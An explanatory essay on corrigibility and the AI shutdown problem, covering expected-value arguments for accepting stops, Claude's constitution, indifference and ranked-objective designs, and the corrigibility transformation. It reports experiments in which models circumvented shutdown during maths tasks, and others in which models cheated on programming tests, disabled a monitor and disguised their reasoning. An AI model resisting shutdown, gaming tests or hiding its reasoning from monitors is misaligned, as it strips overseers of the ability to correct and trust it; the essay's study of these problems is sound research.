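Suppose an AI with sound values and judgment loses 2 in total by accepting every mistaken stop. Suppose also that an AI with a serious flaw would do damage worth 200, and that an overseer who can stop it would prevent three-quarters of that damage.

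| | The AI accepts every stop | The AI resists stops it thinks mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Its values and judgment are sound | −2 | 0 |
| Its values or judgment are seriously flawed | −50 | −200 |

Accepting stops saves 150 if the AI is flawed and loses 2 if it isn't, so it is the better policy when the chance of a serious flaw is above 2/152, or about 1.3 percent. An AI can't exempt itself by reporting that its values are sound, because an AI with a subtle flaw would report the same thing.

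The argument works even if the overseer knows no more than the AI about the task at hand, provided she is more likely to stop harmful behaviour than useful behaviour. If she halted one action in ten at random, she would lose a tenth of a sound AI's benefits and prevent a tenth of a flawed AI's damage. That would be worthwhile only if the AI was likely to do more harm than good overall, in which case nobody should be running it. This calculation also holds only if mistaken stops do little damage, which isn't true of the allergy system.

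Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the values and character the company wants its models to have, relies on similar reasoning. The January 2026 version asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development, as insurance against flaws in training. It acknowledges that an AI that never resists oversight won't resist even when resistance would be good. Anthropic hopes the resulting losses will be small, concedes that they might not be, and accepts them because people can't yet understand and verify an AI's motives and reasoning well enough.

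The constitution also asks that this priority not depend on Claude's doubts about its own judgment. Claude might be confident that a stop is mistaken, and might be right. But people don't have Claude's evidence, and Anthropic wants them to be able to trust Claude on the evidence they do have. This addresses the case where the off-switch argument fails because the AI is sure and so sees no reason to wait.

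Philosophers who object to obedience in general would also object to an AI yielding to its overseers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Paul Wolff held that every rational person has an inviolable duty to act on their own assessment of right and wrong in each case. If an AI can make moral judgments, this principle seems to forbid it to yield whenever it judges yielding wrong. One reply is that a sound AI can include the wider situation in its assessment. If it resists whenever it is sure, people can't tell it apart from a flawed AI that is equally sure, and they lose the protection in the bottom row of the table. The AI can recognise for itself that this is a moral reason to yield. That reason might not be strong enough in every case, though, and where it isn't, the AI couldn't follow both Wolff's principle and the constitution.

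A sound AI might also complain that it is being interrupted because other systems are faulty. Sober drivers put up with breath tests because other drivers are drunk, and the complaint seems weak as long as the interruption is brief. It would be stronger if the AI had interests of its own and the stop were permanent.

Training may not produce the priority that a document describes. Under the constitution, Claude should weigh its priorities together rather than apply them as a strict ranking. Nayebi criticises Constitutional AI, Anthropic's earlier method of training models on written principles, and other methods that combine all norms into one learned score. Such a score does not guarantee that obeying an instruction to stop will outweigh finishing the task when the two conflict.

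*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes tests in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. Instructing them to allow it reduced the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over literally any other instruction reduced its rate to 2 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Stating a priority can make a large difference, but the effect depends on the wording more than is desirable in an emergency.

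### Building an AI that yields

Designers can also try to make an AI yield by changing its goal, without having to persuade it of anything. In the 2015 paper that introduced the term "corrigible", Nate Soares and colleagues examined making the AI *indifferent* to shutdown by giving it a credit equal to whatever it loses by being stopped. If the maintenance agent expects +4 from carrying on and thinks that stops are random, a credit of 4 for each stop gives it the same expected score either way. It won't give up any points to prevent or provoke a stop.

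An AI that is indifferent to being stopped accepts a stop without welcoming it, so it has no reason to repair an unplugged stop button. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they had examined met all their requirements. Nayebi adds that indifference doesn't make an AI honest or ensure that any other AI it creates will yield.

#### Ranked objectives

Nayebi argues that a single reward can't meet all of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every situation where an AI could tamper with its reward and where harmful outcomes score well. His own design, the AI that always waits for approval, gives each of its ranked objectives a separate score. The AI gets +1 on the deference score for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off. Nayebi sets the weights on these scores far enough apart that the lower-ranked scores can't outweigh deference.

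In the running case, task payoffs stay between −50 and 50. Weights of 203 for deference, 150 for the off switch, 102 for truthfulness, 101 for avoiding irreversible effects and 1 for the task would satisfy Nayebi's conditions, assuming that irreversible acts get the full penalty. Acting without approval loses the AI 2 × 203 = 406 points on deference. It could gain at most 204 on truthfulness, 101 on avoiding irreversible effects and 100 on the task, which add up to 405, so it waits however sure it is about the records.

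Real systems would have to learn these scores from data. Nayebi proves that the chance of an AI acting without approval, lying or doing something irreversible grows at most in proportion to its errors in learning and planning. The proof also covers tasks with many steps, and any AIs the AI creates that inherit the same scores.

This AI welcomes the chance to ask, because waiting earns points whatever the answer is. It doesn't welcome being told to stop, and its task score may even lead it to prefer approval. The off-switch score, as written, penalises any change the AI makes to whether the switch works, so an agent that found its switch unplugged would lose points for plugging it back in. It could truthfully report the problem, but it would get no extra points for doing so.

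#### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* starts from almost any goal and changes how the AI scores its actions. First, the AI can refuse stops without penalty, so it has no reason to block them in other ways. Then it scores each action *as if* it were going to refuse, and adds a small bonus if it accepts.

Suppose the maintenance agent thinks that one stop in ten comes at random, that unplugging the button takes effort worth 0.1, and that the bonus is also 0.1.

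| | Original score | Transformed score |
|---|---|---|
| Delete and refuse stops | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Delete and accept stops | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Unplug the button, then delete and refuse stops | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Unplug the button, then delete and accept stops | 3.9 | 4.0 |

The agent refuses stops under the original goal, but under the transformed goal it deletes the records in the usual way and accepts any stop. It chooses each action only by its current score, which already includes the predicted long-term results, so it has no separate reason to protect its goal for later. The paper proves that such an agent performs as well as the original until someone asks for a change, and that it also accepts interruptions partway through an action. One weakness is that the agent has no strict reason to avoid blocking stops when blocking them would not lower its score.

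The bonus rewards willingness to accept a stop, not the stop itself. This avoids a problem from one of the paper's simulations, in which an agent picked fruit and could be corrected if a supervisor saw it pick unripe fruit. A large reward for each correction made the agent pass up ripe fruit to get corrected.

The paper also tested three language models on programming tasks they could pass only by cheating. The models knew that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat.

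| | Told to pass the tests | Also told they could disable the monitor | Given the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0.0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The researchers described the transformed goal only in the instructions, so the results don't show what training on it would do. But the results clearly show that a model can yield without behaving well, because the models almost stopped interfering with the monitor but cheated just as often as before.

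Like an indifferent agent, a transformed one accepts stops without welcoming them. It would have no reason to repair the button unless its original goal gave it one. The paper offers a variant for cases where the original goal already favours accepting changes, in which the agent scores each action by the better of accepting and refusing. With a perfectly informed overseer, the maintenance agent would then value a working button at +9 rather than +4, and would have a reason to repair it. The agent therefore welcomes interruption only when its calculation takes the overseer's knowledge into account.

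### Which circumstances call for a stop

Designing an AI to yield can make it less useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* criticises agents trained to have no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time. In a simple game, an agent that collects coins might be able to press a button to play for five steps instead of two. A fully neutral agent chooses between these at random, even if playing longer would let it collect far more coins. The paper argues that before designers accept losses like this, they should establish when an AI needs to yield and how likely it is to resist in those circumstances.

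The paper's focus on catastrophe does not cover the hospital's records, but the hospital could reasonably add every irreversible deletion to the list of circumstances. Such a list is most useful to the people who design and test the agent, because an agent that has to judge whether a stop falls under the list can get that wrong too. Designers can reduce this problem by choosing conditions that are easy to check, such as whether a command can be undone and whether the person asking is on duty.

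### Mistaken and malicious overseers

An AI that yields regardless of what it believes will also yield to an overseer who is careless, corrupt or working for someone else. *Corrigibility Transformation* warns that people could use its method to move an AI from a broadly beneficial goal to one that serves private interests.

Part of the answer is to limit who counts as an overseer. The paper's agents only have to accept changes made through designated channels, and in one simulation the desired behaviour was to disable an unofficial shutdown signal while leaving the official one alone. The paper also calls for care in deciding who may use each channel and for what, possibly with regulation or oversight bodies. The rules can differ by type of intervention. A hospital might let anyone on the ward pause an agent but require two senior people to change its goals, since a mistaken pause usually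 does far less damage than a mistaken goal change.

That doesn't help if the senior people are corrupt, but an AI can still refuse to do something without resisting being stopped. Suppose an administrator orders the maintenance agent to erase evidence of malpractice. The agent can decline, then let the administrator shut it down. The administrator may still find another way to erase the evidence. Claude's constitution takes this approach. Under it, Claude may act as a conscientious objector, and should withdraw its help and become passive if someone has stolen the model or its proper oversight has been compromised. Even then, Claude should not deceive people, sabotage their work, escape or resist being shut down.

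An AI's refusals protect people less when an overseer can change its values, because the changed AI may no longer refuse. A later version of Nayebi's design penalises an AI for altering its own scores or getting people to alter them, but an attacker could still overwrite the scores. Nayebi proves that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will *ever* misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. This is another reason to guard changes to an AI's goals more strictly than the stop button.

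The agent can also object openly. If the overseer halts the job that is freeing space for the allergy system, the agent can stop and immediately tell her, and whoever is responsible for the emergency department, that the system will crash in four minutes. People who can reverse the mistake then know about it. The objection should be short and easy to check, because an agent that argues at length before it stops is already resisting.

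Yielding would still allow some harm. A criminal with a stolen password could stop an agent that was protecting a hospital from an attack, and the agent's objection might not reach anyone in time. But if we let the agent resist anyone it considered malicious, a flawed agent that mistook an honest overseer for a criminal would resist her too.
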